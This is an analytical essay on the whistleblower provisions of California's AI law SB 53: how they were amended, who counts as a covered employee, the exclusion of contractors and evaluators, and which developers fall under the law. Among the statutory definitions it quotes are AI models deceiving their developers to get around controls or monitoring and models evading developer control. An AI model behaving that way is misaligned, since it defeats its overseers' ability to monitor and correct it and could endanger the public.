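The bill left the appropriations committee on 29 August in a weaker form, but it still protected contractors. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September text, lists them alongside employees. The 5 September amendments removed contractors, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out left external red-teamers and auditors with no protection under the bill.

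The September amendments that removed contractors also excluded most of the company's own staff. They limited protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The February version had protected ordinary employees whatever their job, and had used almost the same phrase to limit which contractors and unpaid advisers qualified.

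The new text also narrowed what an employee could report. Previously it was enough that a developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Now that risk also had to create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public's health or safety. The definition of catastrophic risk now required a single incident, while the July text had also counted a scheme or course of conduct. The new definition excluded harm from lawful federal government activity and from information already public in much the same form.

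The amended bill limited protection to employees whose job duties related to critical safety incidents, but their reports could concern a breach of the transparency rules or a danger that had not yet caused harm. San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill protected only reports about four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death or injury to have already happened, but the committee's summary does not support that reading.

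In the 2 September version of the bill, the protections applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. After 5 September, the ban on retaliation applied to every frontier developer, and only the duty to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel depended on revenue. This widened the protections to cover small companies with very large models, although most of their employees were excluded at the same time.

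The changes were large enough for the Assembly to send the bill back to the privacy committee. On 11 September, Bauer-Kahan limited testimony there to two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The Assembly passed the bill 57–7 the next day, and the Senate held its final vote on 13 September.

It is not publicly known who asked for the removal of contractors. Mebust told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He also said that Wiener had talked with TechNet, an industry association, and that Anthropic had provided technical assistance. Neither fact shows that TechNet or Anthropic requested this amendment. Wiener said on 17 September that he could not recall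 many of the details, and his office declined to say who had been involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

The most useful account comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm they could suffer if insiders revealed proprietary information. He argued that if more people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. He said the sponsors took seriously the companies' wish to protect their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers". Gandhi was defending a compromise his organisation had accepted, so his account is not neutral, but it is direct evidence of why the drafters reduced the number of people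 covered. It does not establish that the provisions would have failed otherwise.

### The scandal and the expert report

Supporters of whistleblower protection could point to a wrong that had already happened, unlike supporters of most AI safety proposals. OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened former employees' equity, and a legislator could object to that without taking a position on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. William Saunders, who signed the Right to Warn letter, described the threat to a US Senate committee in September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto.

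The scandal had some influence in California. In April 2025, SB 53's three sponsoring organisations told the Senate Judiciary Committee that broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements could stop employees from reporting safety concerns to the government. Bommasani and colleagues opened their passage on whistleblowers by citing the Right to Warn letter, and Lawrence Lessig, who had represented Daniel Kokotajlo, was one of the draft's reviewers.

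But the scandal cannot explain where the provisions came from, because SB 1047 already had an employee section when the letter appeared. The sponsors' April letter named OpenAI only as one of four companies that already had an internal reporting process. Wiener's statements to the committees concerned retaliation for reporting risks and did not mention exit agreements, and the bill did not expressly cover contracts for its first four months. The scandal probably made the issue familiar and the sponsors' case easier to believe. It may also have won votes, but no legislator quoted in the committee analyses gives it as a reason.

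It is easier to see how the working group's report could have influenced the governor. Newsom had commissioned it himself, and it treated whistleblower protection as a key means of transparency, so objecting to the idea would have meant disagreeing with his own panel. Supporters stressed this connection. Secure AI Project and its allies told the Assembly that the bill mirrored the report's recommendation on whistleblowers, and Anthropic wrote that SB 53 was in keeping with the direction set by Newsom and the group. The privacy committee quoted the relevant paragraph in both of its analyses.

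Bommasani and colleagues wrote cautiously that policymakers "may consider" protecting reports of more than lawbreaking, and suggested borrowing the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity. They noted that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, which matters because private companies build most of these models. They also thought clear reporting procedures could help protect trade secrets. In a footnote they set aside enforcement and the effect of nondisclosure agreements, although both were central to the dispute at OpenAI. On contractors, they described a trade-off between accountability and cost. San Francisco Public Press overstated their position when it reported that the panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

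Wiener added the whistleblower section to SB 53 on 27 February, almost three weeks before the working group released its draft report. The report was therefore not the reason he added it, though it could have helped to keep the section in the bill.

The report by the governor's experts was at least as favourable to independent evaluation of AI companies as to whistleblower protections, yet the September amendments deleted the bill's requirement for outside audits. The report's support was evidently not enough to save a provision. The whistleblower protections must have had some other advantage, or their opponents must have cared less about them.

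### Low cost and familiar law

The whistleblower protections may have been easier to pass because they don't restrict what a company builds, how it tests its models or when it releases them, and a company that never retaliates would spend little to comply. SB 1047, by contrast, had threatened to block releases altogether. The sponsors also said that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, so requiring one would codify "an emerging industry norm". In its letter of support, Anthropic listed the whistleblower protections among requirements that would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and contrasted the bill with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

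The lack of any opposition letter in April fits this explanation. The bill then contained only the employee section and the computing cluster, so it was an obvious time for companies to object if they found the employee section intolerable. Opposition appears in the record after the bill gained its transparency rules.

Industry groups did object to the employee section later. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet criticized it in a joint letter on the 5 September text, which no longer covered contractors. They argued that AI researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for a company to know when an employee was protected. The Chamber of Progress, another industry association, complained that the definition of catastrophic risk left whistleblowers room for subjective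 interpretation. It also wrote that replacing "critical risk" with "catastrophic risk" had not solved the underlying problem, which suggests that it had disliked the earlier wording too. Industry groups may have been silent in April because they had not yet turned their attention to the bill.

Gandhi's account supports this. He described the companies' main worry as the exposure of secrets and the publicity that might follow, which can cost a company far more than running a hotline. Still, the employee section was only one of five main complaints in the joint letter. The others were about trade secrets, penalties, the bill's focus on large developers, and its treatment of companies that modify models. The employee section was a minor objection for these groups and hardly the reason they opposed the bill.

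The employee section probably faced less pressure for deletion because it required little work from developers, but that can't be the whole explanation for its survival, since more demanding parts of SB 53 survived too. Developers still have to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, all of which take more work than refraining from retaliation.

The sponsors also argued that the protections were a modest extension of existing law. They told the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 53 would take "essentially the same protections" that Californians already had for reporting violations and apply them to catastrophic risks. Much of the procedure already existed. The rules on proof matched those of section 1102.5, and employees could use a whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already ran. Legislators who felt unable to judge the technical arguments about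 AI could treat this part of the bill as ordinary employment law.

The trade associations argued that because California's protections were already robust, rewriting them for a single industry was unnecessary and would cause confusion. They cited Labor Code section 6310, which protects reports of unsafe working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither law is a good fit for most warnings about a dangerous model. The groups also acknowledged that California's protections were deliberately tied to illegal acts to make it clear who qualified, but the sponsors saw that restriction as the gap to close. The associations' concern about certainty had some merit, but their claim that existing law was sufficient had much less.

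After the bill passed, Wiener called the section "a very bold new step" because it protected reports about unsafe practices that might be legal. San Francisco Public Press replied that laws on aviation, railroads and California health care had protected such reports for years. Both were partly right, since the danger standard was well established elsewhere but missing from California's general statute. This may have helped the bill, because supporters could point to a real gap and fill it with a rule that courts already understood. No participant has said this was decisive.

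### Survival through narrowing

The provisions may have survived because they had lost much of their reach. This is the least flattering explanation, and the only one that a participant's account directly supports, at least in part. Companies feared disclosures, and the September amendments reduced the number of people who could make them with legal protection. Newsom, whose office had taken part in the discussions, signed the amended bill. When the privacy committee listed the September changes, including the removal of contractors, it explained that the author had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

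Broader versions of the employee section passed every committee and the full Senate without a single vote against. Opposing votes came only after the section was narrowed, with seven in the Assembly and eight in the Senate. Those votes were on a much larger bill, so they do not show that narrowing the section reduced support. But nothing in the voting record suggests that covering contractors had put the bill's passage at risk.

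If the protections had to be narrowed, it was more likely to satisfy the governor or the companies he listened to. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition, and Wiener had good reason to avoid another veto. This is an inference, since Newsom has not said that he would have refused to sign a bill that protected contractors, and nothing in his earlier veto suggested that he would. The amendments also failed to win over the main trade associations, which thanked Wiener for the improvements but still objected to the employee section.

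In its letter, Anthropic endorsed the amended bill and welcomed its "clear whistleblower protections", but it did not make its support conditional on leaving contractors out. San Francisco Public Press reported that Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53 publicly. Google took no public position. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as compliant with state rules, a request about overlapping regulation rather than employees. This reporting gives no sign that OpenAI openly resisted the whistleblower section, though it might have been expected to resist it most strongly.

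Public opinion does little to show which of these explanations is right. The same outlet cited a survey by TechEquity, an advocacy group that supported the bill, in which 70 per cent of Californians favoured strong AI laws, but the question was about AI laws in general. That support did not stop legislators from weakening several other parts of the bill in September, so it is hard to credit it with saving the whistleblower provisions.

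The bill's history suggests another reason, although nobody involved has offered it. The whistleblower section was half of SB 53 for more than four months, and the Senate unanimously approved the bill in that form. The transparency rules were added later. Cutting the whistleblower section down in September was an easier concession for Wiener than deleting it, which would have meant giving up one of the measures he started with.

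### What New York's outcome implies

New York also considered protections for AI company employees, but its final law has none, even though several of the explanations above applied there too. OpenAI's exit agreements were national news. A ban on retaliation would have restricted models as little in New York as in California. And New York, whose final text borrows heavily from SB 53, could have copied California's narrow version of the section. So none of these factors can have been enough to ensure that a legislature considering the provisions would pass them.

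Two conditions differed between the states. California's governor had commissioned the report that discussed whistleblower protections favourably, so he would have found it harder to set aside than New York's governor would. Only New York's general whistleblower statute has a danger standard and covers contractors, so sponsors in California could argue that existing law left some warnings of danger unprotected. That argument was weaker in New York, where an employee who warned of a serious public danger might already have a claim.

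The gap in California's existing law is therefore the most persuasive single explanation, with the working group's report as a second source of support. It accounts for the outcomes in both states and matches what the sponsors argued in April 2025. It does not rule out the other explanations, since the scandal or the September compromise could have been necessary in California without being sufficient in New York. It also does not explain why the legislature removed contractors from SB 53, when they had the most to gain because California's general statute excludes them. The best evidence on that decision remains Gandhi's account of the companies' fears about trade secrets and publicity.

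## The case that SB 53 gives employees real protection

SB 53 lets AI workers in California report two things that state law had not covered, although the version Newsom signed left out contractors and gave its new protections to only some employees. Employees who work on severe risks can warn the Attorney General of a catastrophic danger even if their company has broken no law. The better reason to think the law has some force is that any employee can report a large developer for ignoring its own published safety plan, which SB 53 made illegal.

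### Who can report, and what

The new protections are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. They apply to a "covered employee", someone whose responsibilities include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many people that includes, but LawAI thinks the wording is broad enough to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way.

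A critical safety incident is any one of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them without authorization, and this leads to death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
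- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

These incidents determine which employees qualify, but the employees can report more than incidents. They need "reasonable cause to believe" their information shows that the developer's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

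For a risk to be catastrophic, it must be "foreseeable and material". The developer's work on a model, whether in developing, storing, using or deploying it, must threaten to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of this harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

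- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially to the harm. Under section 1107.2, a loss in equity value is not property damage, so a fall in a company's share price would not count towards the billion dollars.

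SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger before anyone is hurt, even if the employee turns out to be wrong, as long as they had "reasonable cause to believe" the danger existed. LawAI regards this standard as favourable to whistleblowers. Protection is weaker for purely financial harm. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of data without injuring anyone could meet the property threshold, but an employee who foresaw it might struggle to show a danger to public health or safety.

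SB 53's employee provisions cover more models than the rest of the law. The transparency rules concern frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Labor Code definitions refer to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, with no minimum computing power. Once a company counts as a frontier developer, its covered employees can therefore warn about its smaller models too.

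Employees who are not "covered" have to rely on section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute. It protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, which now includes violations of SB 53. The Legislature confirmed this by stating that the new chapter does not limit the right of other employees to report such violations. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI company staff, accordingly says that the protection extends to every employee based in California.

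The result is a law with two tiers:

| | Warning of catastrophic danger | Report that a developer broke SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Covered employees | Any employee, but not contractors |
| Must the employee suspect a violation of law? | No | Yes |
| Source of protection | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5, plus section 1107.1 for covered employees |
| Recipients outside the company | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency |
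| Models concerned | Any foundation model of a frontier developer | Frontier models |

### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report a danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Inside the company, the report can go to a superior, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The employee can go to the government without first reporting to the company, and can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

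The list omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their incident reports there. Section 1107.1 therefore does not protect an employee who warns that office about a danger, but section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 to it, because that section covers reports to any government agency. LawAI also points out that the law does not define "federal authority", which might not include members of Congress. Neither section protects a public statement, even when the danger is imminent.

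SB 53 limits who can receive employees' reports, which does much to address the companies' fear that insiders would expose their secrets. Reports under the new chapter are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security when doing so. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish an anonymous, aggregated summary of the reports each year. Joshua Achiam's main objection to the Right to Warn letter was that safety staff might publish dangerous information on their own judgement, and SB 53 gives them no right to do that.

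The arrangement works only if officials can judge the warnings they receive. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* gives the example of a report that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Attorney General's office would have to understand the claim, verify it and decide what to do. Transformer considers this a strength of the law because it forces the state to acquire expertise, and notes that the office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. Hiring one is a sensible start, but a single specialist could hardly check a claim about biological weapons alone.

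### Contracts, notices and the internal channel

OpenAI's departing employees had found that a confidentiality agreement could silence them even after the company released them from their promises not to criticise it. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Because the ban covers enforcement, even an agreement signed years before the law took effect cannot stop a covered employee from taking a protected warning to the Attorney General. A separate clause forbids developers to enter into contracts that would prevent covered employees from reporting ordinary lawbreaking under section 1102.5.

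This would have fixed only part of the problem at OpenAI. SB 53 prevents a confidentiality agreement from blocking reports to the listed recipients, but otherwise leaves the agreement in force. A contract that barred an employee from criticising the company in a newspaper would not violate the new chapter, provided it allowed protected reports. The chapter also does not mention former employees, whom OpenAI's exit agreements were meant to restrain.

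Every frontier developer has to tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice in each workplace at all times, give new staff an equivalent notice and periodically send one to remote staff. Alternatively, it can write to each covered employee at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge the letter. A company that chooses the letter has to decide which employees are covered, and the letter would be useful evidence for those who received it if the company later argued in court that they did not qualify.

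Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. To use it, a covered employee needs only a good faith belief that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Middle managers therefore cannot lawfully keep a report from the company's leadership, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know about it.

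LawAI found that a covered employee needs only good faith to use this channel but needs reasonable cause to sue over retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punished them. The law does not forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report, and LawAI thinks they could often succeed, especially if they opened the channel only to the small group of covered employees.

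OpenAI's reporting channel is much broader than SB 53 requires. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, applies to employees, interns, agents and outside workers, and covers any good faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI says it cannot see data that would identify people who use its anonymous Integrity Line. It tells staff they can go to an outside authority without notifying the company first, and mentions the Attorney General's hotline for reporting breaches of SB 53 or "potentially catastrophic safety issues". Drew wrote in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the update followed similar steps by Anthropic and could pressure other AI companies to do the same.

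OpenAI's policy promises less follow-up than SB 53 requires. The company normally promises an update within 30 days to someone who reports misconduct. It promises someone who raises an AI safety concern only that it will follow up and say when its review has ended, and it adds that this review is not a formal investigation. SB 53 requires monthly updates on both kinds of report if they fall within the statute, so a covered employee at OpenAI can demand more than the policy offers.

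### What an employee can do about retaliation

Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking the transparency rules, but an employee who suffers retaliation can sue directly. Section 1107.1 refers to a plaintiff's "successful action" without listing what the plaintiff can recover. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's briefing for employers, interprets the section as allowing damages for any harm, court orders against the company and legal fees. The new remedies add to those in other state laws, including the modest civil penalty under section 1102.5.

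SB 53 uses the same rules of proof as California's existing general whistleblower statute, so once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the burden of proof shifts to the company. This gives the employee a considerable advantage in a dispute over motive, because the company holds most of the documents.

A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case is undecided, but has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. In deciding whether an order is just and proper, the judge has to consider both the direct harm and how the retaliation might discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal by the company does not suspend the order, which can last until the case ends. The company may still discipline or dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. Because a lawsuit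 can take years and a safety researcher can't do the job without access to the company's models, an early order could be worth more than damages at the end.

A court may award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins. LawAI concludes that any employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a violation of SB 53 can also use the favourable rules on proof and seek the temporary orders under the general statute. The two tiers therefore offer much the same remedies and differ mainly in what people can report and how far the law overrides their contracts.

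### Insiders as a way to enforce the law

Supporters' strongest argument begins with SB 53's transparency rules. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews them before release, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. Companies used to publish such plans voluntarily. Failing to follow one now violates state law, so any employee can report it.

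SB 53 also bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. An honest mistake is not a violation if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

The state has few other ways to discover that a company has broken these rules. The company writes the framework, assesses its own models and publishes the results, and it can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. SB 53 does not provide for state inspections, and the Legislature deleted the requirement for independent audits. An employee can compare what the company published with what it did. LawAI therefore describes the whistleblower provisions as an enforcement mechanism for the transparency rules. It says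 that employees can for the first time correct what companies tell the public about their safety frameworks, though only by telling the authorities.

LawAI lists other breaches that any employee can now report, including failing to publish a complete transparency report on a new frontier model, materially changing a framework without publishing a justification, and failing to tell the state about a critical safety incident by the deadline. If an employee reasonably believes that a company has kept an incident from the state, reporting that failure also alerts the state to the incident. Companies therefore have a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, since an employee who does not know might report it again.

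Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models become more capable or competition grows. A company can still drop a commitment openly, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

How much employees can enforce also depends on what companies choose to promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions. An employee can easily tell when a company breaks a promise to run a particular test before release, but a promise to consider risks appropriately is almost impossible to break.

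Companies have also separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a similar Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its older Preparedness Framework to the new legal requirements. Both companies say their voluntary policies go, or may go, beyond what the law requires. An employee who reports a broken promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not be reporting a violation of SB 53, unless the company has also misled the public about it.

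The argument that SB 53 gives employees real protection is persuasive because the law turned a company's own safety commitments into legal duties, so much more conduct counts as a violation.

### An engineer's report, step by step

Suppose a large frontier developer commits in its framework to test the final version of every frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons. An engineer who manages the company's servers sees from the logs that the company ran the test on an earlier version, which it then trained further. The company releases the model without repeating the test and states in its transparency report that it completed every assessment in the framework.

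The engineer now has reasonable cause to suspect two violations, that the company did not follow its framework and that it falsely said it had. If the people who wrote the transparency report reasonably believed that the final version had been tested, the false statement might be an excusable mistake, but the company would still have failed to follow its framework. The engineer does not have to settle this before reporting. She also does not have to show that the model is dangerous or estimate how many people it could kill, which would be very hard without the missing test.

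She is probably not a covered employee, because she manages servers and isn't responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 still protects her if she tells her manager, the Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General or a colleague with authority to correct the problem, but not if she sends the logs to a journalist. Kodama and Chen recommend talking to a lawyer before reporting internally or externally, and say that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations.

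The logs may contain trade secrets, and the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets applies only to confidential reports of suspected legal violations. Because the framework is legally binding, the engineer's report of a suspected breach can qualify if it is made confidentially.

The engineer's confidentiality agreement is a harder problem because SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts protects only covered employees. She would have to rely instead on section 1102.5, which does not mention contracts, and on any assurance the company has given its staff.

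If the company dismissed her a month later, citing poor performance, she could sue. Good reviews before the report and a sudden change afterwards would help her show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

A biosecurity researcher on the company's safety team who found the same logs would be in a stronger position. The researcher would almost certainly be a covered employee, so the company could not use a confidentiality agreement to block the report. The researcher could use the anonymous channel and expect monthly updates. If other evidence suggested the extra training had made the model seriously dangerous, the researcher could also report that danger.

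The Attorney General could sue the company for a civil penalty over the missed test, while the engineer could sue only over retaliation. The state can therefore do more with a report of a breach than with a warning about a lawful danger. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, however serious the danger.

### Which companies the law covers

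These rights against retaliation for a danger warning apply only if the employer is a frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a single model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training in which a model learns from rewards). Companies do not always publish these figures, so outsiders have disagreed about which companies qualify.

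Reporters assumed from the beginning that the law covered all the leading AI companies. Fortune (2025) named OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and CalMatters (2025) gave Google and OpenAI as examples of companies whose employees would be protected. LawAI was much more cautious, writing that as of 26 January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that only OpenAI was a large one. Three days later, Kodama and Chen listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers governed by Californian and European rules. LawAI counted only companies publicly known to meet the threshold, which may explain most of the difference.

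The companies' own behaviour supports the longer list. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53's requirements, it referred to "frontier AI developers like ourselves", and it published the framework that the law requires of large developers. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices align with the law, and the document uses California's measure of a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated frameworks. This is weaker evidence about those three, because approaching European deadlines alone might have led them to do so.

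In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released data on how the company trains its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The data raised the question of whether those models cross the legal threshold. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so these models stay within the threshold even when later training is counted.

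This does not exempt Anthropic from the law. The claim covers most of its models, not all, and Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, pointed out that the largest could still have exceeded the compute threshold. One such model is enough, even if Anthropic never released it, and nothing in the definition suggests that a developer loses its status by training smaller models afterwards. Anthropic has treated itself as covered since before the law took effect.

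Kaplan's disclosure affects what Anthropic's employees can report. The duties to publish a transparency report and follow a framework apply to frontier models, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 apparently fall below the computing-power threshold for that category. If the company skipped a promised test on one of those models, an employee might have no violation of SB 53 to report. A covered employee could still warn of a catastrophic danger from the same model, because the Labor Code provisions cover foundation models of any size. Legislators may not have foreseen how much this difference would matter, but it keeps the danger standard useful as developers build more capable models with less computing power.

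On the available evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic employees can treat their companies as covered. LawAI considers xAI a frontier developer, but xAI owes the duties of a large one only if it and its affiliates together exceeded the revenue threshold in the previous calendar year. Google and Meta easily exceed that threshold and very probably the computing threshold. Employees of less prominent companies may have no way to be sure that their employer is covered. Section 1102.5 might still protect an employee who reasonably but wrongly believed that the employer had violated SB 53. But section 1107.1 binds only actual frontier developers, so an employee who warned of a danger that broke no law could lack that section's protection because the company had used too little computing power in training, a fact only the company knew.

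The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the company qualifies. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) predicts that the definitions will expand over time. However, the Department can only recommend changes. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the September 2025 amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, so any change now needs a new law.

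## The case that SB 53 protects too few people and too few warnings

SB 53 gives fairly good protection to employees who report a breach of its transparency rules. Critics worry more about employees who see a danger that breaks no rule, because the law protects their warnings only if they hold certain jobs and fear a very large harm.

Few of the critics think the law is worthless. LawAI, which has written the most detailed critique, thinks SB 53 "greatly improves" AI safety law in California but achieves "only partial success" on whistleblowing. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin 2025) is harsher, calling the law "all but unusable for whistleblowers". Luskin and San Francisco Public Press both misread the statute in places, making it look weaker than it is, but several of their objections are still valid.

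### Who counts as a covered employee

When a danger involves no violation of the law, only a "covered employee" can rely on SB 53 to warn of it. The term means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but the law does not specify how much responsibility a person needs. LawAI thinks a court may have to decide.

The phrase could be read narrowly to cover only a company's safety team, or only the members who work on catastrophic risk, but a broad reading could cover a large share of the staff. For example, one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to a loss of property. LawAI thinks everyone who works on information security could qualify, because they are all in some sense addressing that risk. The server engineer in the earlier example might then be a covered employee too, if keeping intruders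 out was part of her job.

The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, gives some support to the broad reading. It requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and the Legislature's findings describe whistleblower protections as a key way to increase transparency. But earlier drafts protected employees whatever their job, and the Legislature deliberately dropped that wording in September 2025. A court that knew this history would be reluctant to extend protection to nearly all employees. It would probably protect security staff and people who test models, but not most product engineers.

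SB 53's final wording excludes many employees, "thousands of low- and mid-level staff" according to San Francisco Public Press, but eligibility does not depend on seniority. The law almost certainly covers a junior evaluator who tests models for dangerous capabilities and almost certainly excludes a senior sales executive.

One argument for the restriction is that the people responsible for these incidents are often best placed to judge a risk, as LawAI accepts, so their reports should be better informed. Companies also argued that wider protection would put more trade secrets at risk, according to Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill. But SB 53 protects reports only to managers, certain colleagues and government, so protecting more people would not by itself make trade secrets public.

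The uncertainty also has a cost of its own, because a cautious employee will assume the narrow reading.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53 protects only an "employee", and critics object that this leaves out contractors. San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and LawAI notes that companies hire them for long engagements and important roles, including management.

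Some people a company calls contractors may legally be employees. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that a good lawyer could argue for including certain contractors. The best basis for that argument is probably Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2775*, under which a person who works for pay is presumed to be an employee unless the company proves several things, including that the person is free from its control and direction. The presumption applies "for purposes of this code", which includes SB 53's employee provisions. A company that sets a freelance tester's hours and supervises the work might fail to rebut it. The tester would still have to win an argument about employment status before the court considered the retaliation.

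Agency workers may also be protected by section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute. In FindLaw's text of the statute, "employer" includes a "client employer". LegiScan's *Bill Text* for an unrelated bill defines this as a business that obtains workers from a labor contractor for its usual line of work, excluding businesses with fewer than 25 workers and those using five or fewer supplied workers at a time. A large AI company that relies on agency staff would risk liability if it punished one of them for reporting a breach of SB 53. San Francisco Public Press lists temps among the people SB 53 excludes. That is true of warnings about danger, but it overlooks that section 1102.5 can protect temps who report breaches of SB 53.

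Neither argument helps independent evaluation firms much. Ganz and Koch consider these firms best placed to oversee AI models because they don't face the conflicting incentives that a company's own staff do. If a developer ignores an evaluator's concern, a nondisclosure agreement can stop the evaluator from taking it to the developer's board, a regulator or the public. LawAI adds that evaluators have no protection if they take part in a government investigation.

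SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to let any member of the public report a critical safety incident. An evaluator could use this channel, but it covers incidents rather than warnings, and the office may choose not to review what the public sends. SB 53 would not stop the developer from ending the evaluator's contract or suing over the disclosure. An evaluator's best hope may be that a covered employee at the developer reads the findings and reports them. The lack of protection for evaluators seems to be the most serious gap in who is protected, and a court could do little about it even if it read the law broadly.

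LawAI also criticises SB 53 for not protecting whistleblowers' relatives, since couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 already forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because a family member made a protected report, but the gap remains for relatives of people who warn of a danger that breaks no law.

### More than 50 casualties in a single incident

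San Francisco Public Press says SB 53 offers no protection "before harm occurs", and Luskin objects that a concern can be worth reporting even if it doesn't end in disaster. Both mistake the list of critical safety incidents, which determines who qualifies for protection, for a list of what employees can report. Luskin also omits the fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, which requires no injury.

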